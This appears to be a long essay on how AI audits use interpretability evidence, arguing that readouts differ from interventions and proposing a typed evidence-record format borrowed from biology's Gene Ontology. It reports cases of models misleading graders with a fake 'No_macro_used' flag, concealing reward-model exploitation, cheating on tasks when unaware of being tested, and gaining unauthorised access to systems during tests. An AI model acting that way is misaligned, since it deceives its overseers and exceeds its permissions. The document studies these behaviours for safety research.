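Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Korean or another language. In five such transcripts, the NLA descriptions mentioned that language well before the model wrote in it. One prompt contained the word "vodka", which could have explained the Russian, but the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed it to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples in the data.

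Changing the word "vodka" was an intervention on the input, and it showed that the word was not a necessary cue. The faulty training examples are a strong candidate for the cause, but confirming this would require training a model without them. Anthropic would presumably want to repair such data anyway, so the readout was useful even without that confirmation because it helped people find where to look.

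Another case concerned honesty. The user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the NLA descriptions, it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this, showing that a feature for numbers ending in 91 outcompeted one for the tool's 92.

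The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. This conclusion about motive is plausible, but it is drawn from a readout and a derived attribution. It also relies on the absence of earlier references to deception, which the blackmail evaluation gives reason to distrust. A direct test would suppress the early answer to see whether the model then reports 492, and separately suppress whatever the descriptions call deception to see whether the model starts to mention the conflict.

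Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, includes a transcript in which the model was told to complete a task without macros. The model used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used", set to true. The NLA descriptions described the variable as a trick to mislead whoever graded the work.

To study this kind of reasoning causally, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a much simpler case in Opus 4.6. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the NLA description of one prompt token, changing "reward" to "penalty", and used the reconstructor to convert both versions into vectors. With ĥ_edit and ĥ_orig for the two vectors, they steered along the difference:

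Δ = ĥ_edit − ĥ_orig

Adding a multiple of Δ at that token made the model give odd numbers far more often, and more often than adding a random vector did. This interventional effect on behaviour supports the description of what the model was responding to. However, a random vector is an easy control to beat, as Eftekharizadeh's scrambled-label directions showed. The rate of the behaviour also changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the set-up through Anthropic's public interface. Even a more robust result would be about Opus and odd numbers, and wouldn't establish why Mythos Preview added its variable.

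The same technique gave mixed results on a rhyming couplet, where the descriptions suggested Opus was planning to end on "rabbit". Steering with an edited description that mentioned a mouse changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. Replacing the whole activation with the reconstructed one had no effect on the rhyme in Opus, but it worked in Claude Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier research had located the planning. An auditor who tried only the replacement could have concluded that the description was wrong.

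### Suppressing awareness and measuring behaviour

Auditors have to suppress a model's suspicion that it is being tested to find out whether that suspicion improves its behaviour. Anthropic did this in its 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The auditors turned down internal representations related to testing, and in some scenarios the model then misbehaved more often. Its good behaviour in those scenarios had depended partly on the representations, or on something else that the edit disturbed. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind used this audit as the opening case study in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes the same design in the audit of Mythos Preview, where Anthropic looked for unspoken awareness of being tested in the activations and then studied whether suppressing it changed behaviour.

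The latest case is the November 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes as one underlying model with different safeguards. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the pseudonymous writer cheema (2026), examines how the card measures evaluation awareness. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readouts connect the awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

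The card defines a high score as a case in which the model "lets that awareness shape a substantive choice". This is a causal claim, but the score comes from readouts. A judge may see that awareness was active just before the model chose the careful option, but would see the same thing if the model would have chosen that option anyway.

The main complaint in cheema's post is that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on behaviour. Suppose, for example, that out of 1,000 transcripts, 430 are aware and 20 contain misconduct, all of them among the unaware ones. If suppressing awareness changed nothing in the 430, the misconduct rate would stay at 2%. If awareness was the only thing preventing misconduct in all 430, suppressing it would raise the rate to 45%. Rerunning a sample of the 430 with awareness suppressed would narrow this range, but collecting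 more readouts would not.

An outside experiment suggests that the effect may be large in at least one setting. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the LessWrong writer peralice took a coding task that tempts models to cheat and added one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

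This was an intervention on the prompt, so it shows that the added line changed behaviour, but not that it did so through the representations Anthropic's investigators read. The mention of "behaviour" could also have hinted at the task's purpose, so a line about a speed benchmark would have been a useful comparison. The post describes its results as very tentative, and the chart covers a single environment.

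### Matching the evidence to the decision

| Decision | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Send a transcript to a human reviewer | A readout whose hit rate and false-alarm rate hold in deployment |
| Choose what to investigate next | Any readout or derived attribution that does better than guessing |
| Name the cause of a behaviour | An intervention on the suspected cause, with suitable controls |
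| Predict that a fix will work | An intervention that resembles the fix, tried on new prompts |
| Rule out a motive | An intervention that removes the suspected motive, and a check that it really did |

A monitor can detect misconduct even if no one knows what causes it. Suppose a developer handles a million transcripts a day, of which 100 contain serious misconduct. A monitor that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest produces 90 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so roughly one alarm in 12 is real. This calculation is the same whether the monitor reads a feature that drives the misconduct or one that merely accompanies it. But if users write differently from the people who made the test data, and the false-alarm rate rises to 0.3%, only about one alarm in 34 is real. The developer therefore needs to measure the monitor's error rates on deployment traffic, and cannot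 get them by ablating the feature.

A monitor that covers every transcript also has to use little compute. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run one on every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Probes and SAEs need much less compute. The researchers plan to use NLAs more narrowly, to check for unspoken awareness of testing in future audits before release.

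Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the quality of an NLA's leads for finding the root cause of a model's odd behavior, using a model for which they already knew the cause. Other researchers had trained this version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. An AI agent had to discover why the model did odd things, such as putting chocolate in recipes. Agents that could use an NLA and talk to the model sometimes succeeded without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. SAEs trained on the same generic text as the NLA did not reliably help.

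The verbalizer in this experiment began as a copy of the trained model, so it had already learned the content of the invented documents. When it named the fictitious study behind them, it may have read the name from the activation or recalled it from its own training. The source hardly matters to an auditor looking for a lead, since the lead was right, but it would matter to someone claiming that the activation contained the study's name. The result also depended on the layer, as an NLA trained further up the network never mentioned reward models.

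A description can also suggest a fix that nobody has tried. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic writes that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware that these actions are transgressive. A developer might infer that restating the rules won't help, because the model already recognises the violation. That is a prediction about an intervention. The model's representation of the rule may have little influence on its choice, in which case strengthening that influence might work very well.

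Ruling out a motive is the most demanding decision in the table. If auditors suppress a direction labelled "deception" and the model still omits the tool's answer, deception may have played no part, or the edit may have missed another representation of it. Auditors who find no effect need a positive control, such as a task in which the same edit stops a known deception.

### An outside judgement of audit evidence

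Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. One supporting claim relies on the alignment assessment, the part of an audit that tests for misaligned behaviour. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than Anthropic believes.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of this argument in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"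 and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

An informed outsider can therefore accept an audit's conclusion while finding its evidence about motives insufficient. However, Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they were assessing Anthropic's account of its evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

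METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Opus 4.6, found less to criticise in how Anthropic reported its evidence. It judged the evidence "generally clearly represented", but found some places where more analysis would help. Clear reporting lets outsiders see where evidence is insufficient, but it can't replace the missing evidence.

### Does success on a proxy task carry over?

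Some researchers think interpretability should focus less on causes and more on results. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and colleagues explain why Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team has moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on safety problems. They measure progress on proxy tasks that stand in for the problem they care about. They also recommend starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and trying complex ones only when those fail. On this view, a probe that catches bad transcripts is useful even if nobody knows what its direction represents.

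Joshi and colleagues accept that this approach has a long history in science, but ask when we should expect success on a proxy to generalise. They cite highly accurate probes whose directions fail to steer reliably, and an ablation that suppresses a behaviour on the test set although the same circuit proves brittle on other data. They recommend stating which quantity a method estimates and which interventions the claim covers, so that others can work out where the result should hold.

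For an alarm, Nanda and colleagues have the stronger argument, provided that the proxy data resemble deployment. The objection is much stronger for fixes, most clearly because of evaluation awareness. Every test before release is a proxy for deployment, and a model that recognises tests may behave differently once deployed. If Fable 5.2 cheats in 7% of runs when told about a benchmark and 34% otherwise, a fix that appears to work in tests the model can recognise may do little elsewhere.

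The disagreement shrinks when the proxy task includes an intervention and measures its effect on behaviour. Steering Sonnet 4.5 away from awareness was pragmatic in Nanda's sense, because it applied a simple method to a pressing problem and didn't require a complete account of the network. It was also the kind of intervention Joshi and colleagues ask for, with behaviour as the outcome.

Other critics object that the pragmatic view abandons understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that when researchers have to beat simpler methods on a metric, the metric replaces understanding as the goal. It calls NLAs a failure both as a route to understanding and as a practical tool, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description and the verbalizer may hallucinate the thoughts an auditor is looking for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede both technical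 points. But their agents found the hidden cause in the altered Haiku model, so calling NLAs a practical failure is too strong.

### Has a correlation misled an audit?

None of the cases above includes a decision that later proved wrong because an auditor mistook a correlation for a causal effect. The documented misses are of other kinds. *Section 4a*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview system card, describes a 24-hour round of alignment testing before Anthropic began using the model internally. The testing found no coherent misaligned goals, but it missed the most concerning behaviours.

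Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. Anthropic's first scan, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that the company raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of disclosures about behaviour in cybersecurity tests, not because of a new reading of activations.

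The danger of a causal misreading in an audit is therefore inferred from experiments in which readouts and effects disagree, and from audit wording that already goes further than its readouts, as in the definition behind the 43%. That definition may still prove accurate for most of the transcripts it covers. A causal misreading could also go unnoticed for a long time, because a developer would discover it only by running the missing intervention or by relying on a fix that failed.

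## A record format that keeps the two apart

Anyone who sees the 43% figure for Mythos 5.2 outside its system card cannot tell that it came from readouts. Probe accuracies and attribution weights have the same problem when someone copies them out of their original files. One remedy is to store the evidence type with every number, in a form that software can check.

The record format proposed here keeps observational and interventional evidence apart. Nobody has tried the whole format, but many of its parts have precedents, mostly in biology, where databases have labelled their evidence for over twenty years.

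### Evidence codes in biology

The Gene Ontology (GO) is a shared vocabulary for describing what genes do. Curators read papers and link a gene's product, usually a protein, to a term such as "pollen tube growth". Each of these annotations includes a code for the kind of evidence behind it, according to Gene Ontology's *Guide to GO evidence codes*. The codes fall into six categories, including experimental evidence, computational evidence and automatically generated annotations.

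Two of the experimental codes resemble measurements on neural networks. Curators use "Inferred from Expression Pattern" when a gene is active at the time or place of a process, which is similar to finding that a feature fires on texts about deception. They use "Inferred from Mutant Phenotype" when altering the gene changed the organism, which is closer to an ablation. GO counts both as experimental, so a format for interpretability needs a different main division to separate observation from intervention.

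The Evidence and Conclusion Ontology (ECO) offers a much finer vocabulary, with 1,941 terms by late 2021. Nadendla, Jackson and colleagues (2021) explain in *ECO* that it separates the type of evidence from the assertion method, meaning whether a curator or a computer made the annotation. Interpretability needs that distinction too, because language models now do some labelling and make mistakes, as in the survey by Joshi and colleagues.

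### Fields for every result

In the proposed format, each result has its own row. The imagined row for the "deception" feature therefore becomes several rows, with separate ones for the probe accuracy, the explanation score, the attribution weight and the steering effect. Every row must state:

- the evidence type (readout, derived attribution or interventional effect) and whether a person or a program assigned it
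- the estimand
- the unit
- the model version, including any fine-tuning
- the input distribution, meaning the prompts and how the researchers chose them
- the sample size

The closest precedent for making the evidence type compulsory is *The Minimum Information about a Molecular Interaction CAusal STatement (MI2CAST)*, a standard for recording causal claims about molecules. Curators who follow it must record the type of evidence using ECO terms, even when the evidence is only a remark by a paper's author.

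The estimand field follows the advice of Joshi and colleagues. They also ask for the equivalence class, the set of hypotheses that cannot be distinguished using the evidence. The format omits it because working it out takes an analysis like the one Kadu and colleagues did for patching, and few people would fill in the field honestly. Estimands come from a shared list of short names so that software can match rows that estimate the same thing, which it could not do if people wrote their own descriptions.

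Each evidence type can be paired only with certain estimands. For example, a readout cannot have the estimand "change in the lie rate". The Gene Ontology has a similar restriction, listed among the checks in its *gorule report*. With few exceptions, curators may use expression patterns only to support terms for biological processes. They can't use these patterns to claim that a protein carries out a particular chemical reaction.

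The format deliberately has no confidence field, because one would look useful but give readers very little information. Annotators in the survey by Joshi and colleagues barely agreed on how confident to be (an alpha of 0.11). In *ECO-CollecTF* (Hobbs, Goralski and colleagues, 2021), trained curators rated their confidence in each label and mostly chose "High".

### Fields that depend on the evidence type

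| Evidence type | Additional required fields |
|---|---|
| Readout | Method, and a comparison score such as the accuracy of guessing or of the same probe on an untrained model |
| Derived attribution | The approximation or substitute model, and the row number of any intervention that checked the result (or "none") |
| Interventional effect | Kind, site, strength, baseline, output metric, control and control result |

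For an intervention, the kind is ablation, steering, or patching in a stated direction. The site is the layer, component and token position. The strength is the amount added or the value put in, and the baseline is the run that the researcher compares with the altered run. A researcher who ran no control must write "none", so that readers can filter those rows out. Rejecting the rows would encourage people to leave results unpublished or invent a token control.

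GO also has rules of this kind. Under one listed in Gene Ontology's *assigned by gorule report*, an annotation that a curator inferred from other knowledge about the gene must name the GO term the curator started from. Gene Ontology's *Annotation set inference and validation (Archived)* describes the general method of checking some fields against the values in others. According to ontobio's *GO Rules Engine*, each rule in the software has an identifier, a title and a setting for what happens on failure, and the software produces a message for any line that breaks a rule.

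Some of this would be easy to add to existing tools. Neuronpedia has a page where people can validate an attribution graph before uploading it. The page's schema uses a 2018 version of JSON Schema, which supports conditions such as "if the evidence type is an interventional effect, then the control is required".

Every field also needs a single meaning. Curators use GO's qualifier "co-localizes with" to mean either that a protein is only loosely attached to a structure or that the experiment was too coarse to tell whether the protein belongs to it. Gaudet and Dessimoz point out in *Gene Ontology*, a guide to the database's pitfalls, that users can't tell which meaning a curator intended. "Baseline" could easily cause the same problem, since some researchers use it for the unaltered run and others for the value that replaces an activation.

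### "Not tested" and "tested, no effect"

Every row has a status. If the status is "tested", the row must have a value, and an interventional effect must also have an interval. If it is "not tested", the row must not have a value, not even a zero.

GO distinguishes three situations that a spreadsheet would probably show as the same blank cell. A "NOT" qualifier means that evidence shows the gene product lacks a function. The code "No biological Data available" means that curators looked and found nothing as of a certain date (Gene Ontology, 2002). No annotation means that no curator has reviewed the literature on that gene product, according to Gaudet and Dessimoz. When curators use the no-data code, they must leave the column for supporting entries empty, according to Gene Ontology's *No biological Data available (ND) evidence code*.

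Negative results may still be scarce. Fewer than 1% of the experimental annotations in one large GO collection were negative when Gaudet and Dessimoz wrote, partly because such results are harder to establish and publish. Interpretability researchers have less reason to leave them out, since a sweep of ablations produces null results automatically. They also don't need to write a row for every feature they skipped. A run that ablates 150 of 8,192 features can list the 150 once, along with the rule that selected them, and software can mark the other 8,042 as not tested.

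The file should never record a result only as "no effect." A measured change of 0.00 leaves room for a large effect if the interval is ±0.30, but not if it is ±0.01. The format therefore stores the change and its interval so that readers can judge the effect themselves.

Two tests of the same component may also disagree. GO lists the plant protein ARR2 as both involved and not involved in the response to the hormone ethylene, because two laboratories got different results. The second laboratory suggested the growth medium might explain the difference. The proposed format would likewise keep both rows, so a reader could compare their inputs and strengths to look for the reason.

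### Two records and a bad query

Here are two records for the "deception" feature, using the imaginary numbers from the beginning:

```json
{"id": "r1", "component": "20/48113", "status": "tested",
 "evidence_type": "readout", "typed_by": "software",
 "estimand": "lie_probe_accuracy",
 "value": 0.91, "interval": [0.86, 0.94], "unit": "share of answers",
 "model": "example-8b, version 3", "inputs": "secrets-v1", "n": 200,
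 "readout": {"method": "threshold on the activation",
             "comparison": "always guess 'lie'", "comparison_value": 0.51}}
```

```json
{"id": "r2", "component": "20/48113", "status": "tested",
 "evidence_type": "interventional_effect", "typed_by": "software",
 "estimand": "lie_rate_change_steering",
 "value": 0.02, "interval": [-0.01, 0.05], "unit": "share of answers",
 "model": "example-8b, version 3", "inputs": "secrets-v1", "n": 200,
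 "intervention": {"kind": "steering", "site": "layer 20, all tokens",
                  "strength": 8, "baseline": "same prompts, unaltered",
                  "output_metric": "answer contradicts the key",
                  "control": "random direction, same length",
                  "control_value": 0.01}}
```

The second interval assumes that steering turned seven true answers false and three false answers true, a net change of four in 200.

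Suppose the file also holds the hypothetical second feature, with a probe accuracy of 0.60 and a steering effect of +0.40. A user who wants the most important features for deception might write:

```sql
SELECT component, value
FROM results
ORDER BY value DESC;
```

The returned values are 0.91, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.02. Feature 48113 has both the highest and lowest values, so a user who keeps only the top result for each feature will rank it above the one that changes 40 answers in 100. The user can't tell the two kinds of value apart by their units, because both are shares of answers.

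The proposed rule runs before any sort, average or maximum:

```python
def check_comparable(rows):
    for field in ("evidence_type", "estimand", "unit"):
        found = {row[field] for row in rows}
        if len(found) > 1:
            raise ValueError(f"Cannot rank together: {field} = {sorted(found)}")
```

For this query, the check stops at the first field and reports that the rows include both readouts and interventional effects. If the user restricts the query to `lie_rate_change_steering`, the check passes and the second feature comes first. A difference in model version or inputs would produce a warning instead of an error, because queries are often meant to compare models.

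This rule appears to be new. GO checks annotations when someone submits them but doesn't control how users later combine them. A schema like Neuronpedia's couldn't control this either, because both records are valid and the mistake is ranking them together.

### Keeping the label on export

The check works only on queries run through software that includes it. Many users will download a table and sort it in a spreadsheet, so the exported table needs its own protection.

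In exported tables, each estimand has its own column, and the column's name starts with the evidence type, as in `readout.lie_probe_accuracy` and `effect.lie_rate_change_steering`. This leaves no general "value" column to sort by. Anyone who copies a column into another file also copies the label, unless they rename it. Untested cells contain the words "not tested", which many programs can't average. This will annoy some users, but silently treating the cells as zeros would be worse.

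A label in a neighbouring column is easier to lose. The protein STRADA looks like an active kinase, an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to other molecules, but experiments show it isn't. GO records this as the kinase term plus the qualifier "NOT", so a user who drops the qualifier column will conclude that STRADA is an active kinase. Gaudet and Dessimoz warn that such errors are easy to miss because so few annotations have qualifiers.

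GO has also moved information into the code itself. Annotations from studies of many genes at once used to have the same codes as those from experiments on single genes, and most users could not tell them apart. *Annotation of gene product function from high-throughput studies using the Gene Ontology* introduced five new codes for the high-throughput annotations. All five begin with H, so anyone who sees the code is warned that the annotation came from such a study.

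Converting labels from one vocabulary to another can corrupt them. Databases that use ECO's detailed terms must translate them into GO's broader codes when they submit data. Software used to do this by moving up ECO's hierarchy until it reached a term with a matching code. When ECO's editors reorganised the hierarchy, some terms moved to a different branch, and the software occasionally gave them the wrong code. Nadendla and colleagues solved this by storing the GO code with each ECO term and requiring one for every new term. On a smaller scale, the proposed format also stores the broad evidence type in every row, even where readers could infer it from the method.

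### What a composite score inherits

The row for a composite score lists its input rows, their weights and all their evidence types. For example, the overall score in *SAEScientist-Bench* would have the types "readout" and "interventional effect", with weights of two-thirds and one-third.

A composite's row lists the type of every input, because recording only the weakest type would hide the contribution of an intervention and treat good and bad combinations alike. Zhang and colleagues corrected gradient estimates with a few exact measurements, combining a derived attribution with interventional effects. Both concerned the same quantity, so the row for such an estimate lists two types and one estimand. An average of probe accuracy and steering effect also has two types, but it doesn't estimate a single quantity. Its creator has to write "none" for the estimand, and software can then restrict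 its ranking to scores from the same formula.

A text label also takes the type of the evidence it is based on. If a language model wrote "deception" after reading the texts on which a feature fires, the label is a readout, and the exported table should show it as `readout.label`. Steering the feature later does not change that label's type, although someone could write a second label based on the steered text.

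Recording the source rows also helps expose circular evidence. Suppose one program labels a feature from its top texts, a second uses the label to choose test prompts, and a third finds that the feature fires on those prompts. The third result looks like independent confirmation but isn't. GO's curators avoid a similar loop. According to *Ten Quick Tips for Using the Gene Ontology*, when they infer a gene's function from a related gene in another species, they do not use that inference as evidence about the related gene.

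### How well biology's labels have worked

Evidence labels are practical on a large scale. Nadendla and colleagues report that in UniProt, a major protein database, at least 98.9% of the proteins in each of its two collections have annotations that use ECO terms. It is less certain that the labels are correct or that anyone uses them well.

Chen, Geard and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic consistency assurance for literature-based gene ontology annotation*, list the wrong evidence code as one of four main types of error. In their example, a study compares pollen from plants with different variants of one gene. The record should have the mutant-phenotype code, but it has the code for interactions between genes. They knew of no software that checked whether curators had chosen the right code, so they trained a language model to do it. Its precision was only 0.52, compared with 0.69 for a second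 model trained to find errors in the GO terms, though both did better on predictions made with higher confidence. They created the errors themselves by altering good records, so their results don't show how often curators choose the wrong code.

Misuse by readers is easier to find. Many researchers who train programs to predict gene function keep only the annotations with experimental codes because they think this avoids bias. *Automatic Gene Function Prediction in the 2020's* points out that these codes include evidence from genes that are active together. Testing a program against these annotations is therefore partly circular if it predicts function from the same kind of data. The filter also discards fairly reliable automatic annotations. Some of the better manual annotations began as automatic ones that curators later reviewed, according to *Progress and challenges in the computational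 prediction of gene function using networks*.

The tools are part of the problem, because most of those that Gaudet and Dessimoz describe let users include or exclude all automatic annotations, but not choose among the methods behind them. *ScGOclust*, a more recent tool that compares cell types between species, has a strict setting that excludes evidence from expression patterns, because a change in a gene's activity might be a consequence of a biological process and not part of it. An interpretability researcher could make the same argument for leaving out features that merely fire when a model lies.

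People have used GO's evidence codes a great deal, but often as a rough measure of quality. Interpretability researchers would probably use three evidence types the same way.

### Typed evidence channels

A proposal from late 2026 would attach the labels earlier, when someone requests the data from a running model. In *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought*, Conklin and North (2026) describe an interface where people can inspect and revise the reasoning in a long conversation with an AI. The interface may show a model's written rationale, a cited source, the result of a tool call and an activation side by side. Each is evidence of something different, so Conklin and North ask model providers for "typed evidence channels" to keep them apart.

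Conklin and North's list of requirements overlaps with the format above. It includes stable identifiers for runs and models, the layer and token position, the version of the method, and an explicit report when data are partial, redacted or unsupported. Requests to observe a model must also remain distinguishable from requests to intervene on it. If a measurement is unavailable, they want the interface to stop rather than generate a substitute that looks like a measurement, the way a zero in an untested cell does.

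The two proposals would work well together. If a provider's software has separate commands for reading an activation and for changing one, it can fill in the evidence type itself, so nobody has to remember whether a number came from an altered run. Derived attributions would still need their own type, because a gradient or a substitute model can estimate an effect without any request to intervene.

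None of this exists in the interface yet. The prototype displays text and graphs, and measurements of a model's internals are planned. Conklin and North cite a study in which interpretability techniques did not help AI agents predict a model's counterfactual behaviour. They therefore want to test whether displaying these measurements improves people's decisions compared with showing the transcript alone.

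### The work of filling in the fields

Curating evidence by hand is slow. *Crowdsourcing biocuration* (Ramsey, McIntosh and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition in which students wrote GO annotations and earned points for correct ones. Over eight years, 792 participants submitted 11,123 annotations, and 4,913 of them (44%) entered the GO database after experienced judges reviewed them.

GO's curators have to reconstruct an experiment from someone else's paper. In interpretability, the program that runs the experiment already has most of the information the record needs. The intervention function in circuit-tracer, for example, could write its settings into the record. A person would still have to choose the estimand and describe the prompts, but only once per run, even if the run produces fifty thousand rows.

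Controls add more work, because each one needs extra runs of the model. The format doesn't require them, since researchers can write "none". But that entry makes the omission visible, and some researchers may decide that running a control is easier than explaining why there isn't one.

### Borderline cases

Some results will not fit neatly into the three types, and people will disagree about others. In the ECO-CollecTF project, at least three trained curators labelled each of 84 papers. Their agreement on which sentences gave evidence for a conclusion was 0.69 on Cohen's kappa. It was 0.55 on a version of kappa that also counts how similar their chosen ECO terms were, but Hobbs and colleagues calculated that perfect agreement would have scored only about 0.63 on that version. Choosing among three types should be easier than choosing among well over a thousand terms, but nobody has measured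 agreement on the three types.

Assigning the evidence type to each result rather than to the method removes one source of disagreement. ECO takes this approach, defining evidence as the use of a technique to support a conclusion. For example, Billa used the logit lens to test whether an answer was readable from a layer, which is a readout. Neuronpedia's lists of top tokens use a similar calculation to estimate what a feature promotes, so they are derived attributions.

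Some other results are hard to classify because the experiments alter activations but measure a readout. Examples are SAEBench's SCR and TPP tests, and the experiment in which researchers steered Opus 4.6 and counted NLA descriptions of testing. The format requires annotators to mark such results "unclassified" and give a short reason. The results remain searchable, but software won't rank them with effects on the model's output. If two annotators disagree, the row stores both labels, much as Hobbs and colleagues published each curator's annotations separately.

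"Unclassified" must not become a default. ECO once had a term, "protein assay evidence", that covered any evidence involving a protein, however different the experiments. Nadendla and colleagues retired it because it was too vague. If a large share of a dataset ends up unclassified, the format probably needs a fourth evidence type, most obviously one for effects on internal readouts.

### Old results without provenance

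Much of the existing data has no record of how it was produced. GO had the same problem and once used a code for "Not Recorded". The code appears in *Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations*, and *Quality of Computationally Inferred Gene Ontology Annotations* later describes it as obsolete. GO's early curators also relied heavily on statements by papers' authors, which let them build up the database quickly. By the time of *A guide to best practices for Gene Ontology (GO) manual annotation*, curators were replacing annotations based on those statements with ones that cite direct evidence.

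The proposed format allows "not recorded" for imported data but not for new results. For many imported files, a converter can supply a more specific label. It can mark link weights in Neuronpedia's graphs as derived attributions and node activations as readouts, because the file format determines both. The name of the substitute model may still be missing, since Neuronpedia makes the links to the transcoders optional. A file of importance scores submitted to MIB would remain "not recorded" unless someone found the accompanying paper.

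Guessing a missing label would be worse than leaving it blank, because a wrong label looks the same as a right one and would pass every software check. It may be best to rerun the experiments behind the most-used results and leave the other records as they are.

### When a causal label makes a weak experiment look strong

The label "interventional effect" could give a poor experiment more authority than it deserves. This is likely because GO users often treat its evidence codes as a measure of confidence. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2023* warns against assuming that experimental codes are always the most reliable. Evidence from a mutant can suggest a gene's function without settling it, while experts review some non-experimental annotations twice.

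Suppose steering one feature in a network has an effect of 0.40, against 0.35 for its control, and steering another has an effect of 0.20, against 0.02. A user who sorts by effect will choose the first, although it exceeds its control by only 0.05, compared with 0.18 for the second. The exported table therefore lists the difference first and the raw effect after it. The difference is only useful if the control is good, and a researcher can still make a weak effect look specific by comparing it with a random direction that does nothing.

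Even a well-controlled effect supports only a limited claim. Joshi and colleagues describe a successful steering direction as a handle for controlling behaviour. It doesn't show that the model represents the concept, because the direction may mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut that the model doesn't normally use. To support that stronger claim, they would want further evidence, such as the same effect on different kinds of prompts. The estimand in the second record is therefore a change in the lie rate under steering, with no mention of "deception".

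No field in the record can show that an intervention works by activating a dormant pathway, as a patch does in the network that Makelov and colleagues built. That patch would pass every validation rule here. But the record can give a sceptical reader the site, strength and baseline needed to repeat the experiment and try a different one.

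## Reporting rules for papers and audit reports

An auditor can look up feature 48113 in a well-labelled dataset and still write that it "drives" deceptive answers, because the format of the records doesn't control the wording of reports. Interpretability researchers have therefore proposed rules for what papers should state. Lin and Liu's rules apply to papers that make causal claims, Joshi and colleagues' to any claim about a model's internals, and Kadu and colleagues' only to activation patching.

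### The three checklists

Lin and Liu borrow from econometrics, where authors who claim that a policy caused an outcome normally state the assumptions behind the claim. Their protocol has five requirements:

1. Say in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or an associational one. Wording that could mean either is not acceptable.
2. If the claim is causal, name the identification strategy, which is the method that links the data to the causal conclusion.
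3. Include a numbered section of identification assumptions, with reasons and evidence for each one.
4. For each core assumption, give a test, a sensitivity analysis, or a finding that would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if the key assumptions failed.

The third and fourth requirements would catch a paper that reports a good score and treats it as proof of a mechanism. Lin and Liu list four common scores and what each leaves untested:

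| Method | Usual score | Untested assumption | Why the score doesn't test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Change in a logit difference | The circuit includes every pathway, and the patch activates no dormant one | The effect can travel through a parallel or dormant pathway |
| SAE steering | Change in behaviour when a feature is turned up | The SAE's features are the model's own units and can't be split further | A feature can affect behaviour without being such a unit |
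| Causal abstraction, which matches activations to the variables of a simpler causal model | How well the two match when someone intervenes | The search found a real correspondence | The optimiser can learn a spurious match |
| Probing with ablation | Effect of the ablation | The concept is in one small place, and the ablation removes all of it | A null effect can mean that the concept is spread out |

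The last row applies to the "deception" feature. The model lied 102 times with the feature and 102 times without it, but this could happen if the model also represented deception elsewhere. All four rows assume that the researchers intervened. A paper with only a probe has weaker evidence for a causal claim, because the probe's accuracy tests none of the assumptions that claim would need.

Joshi and colleagues offer a form with seven entries. Here it is filled in for an auditor who has the probe accuracy of 0.91 and wants to write that feature 48113 "drives" deceptive answers:

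| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| What the study measured (the estimand) | Accuracy in telling lies from other answers using only the feature's activation |
| Level of the method | Association |
| Level of the claim | Intervention, because "drives" implies that changing the feature would change the answers |
| Is the method's level high enough? | No |
| Alternatives not ruled out | The secret in the prompt activates the feature and separately causes the lies |
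| Robustness tests | None |
| Where the finding applies | These 200 prompts, and not other kinds of lying |

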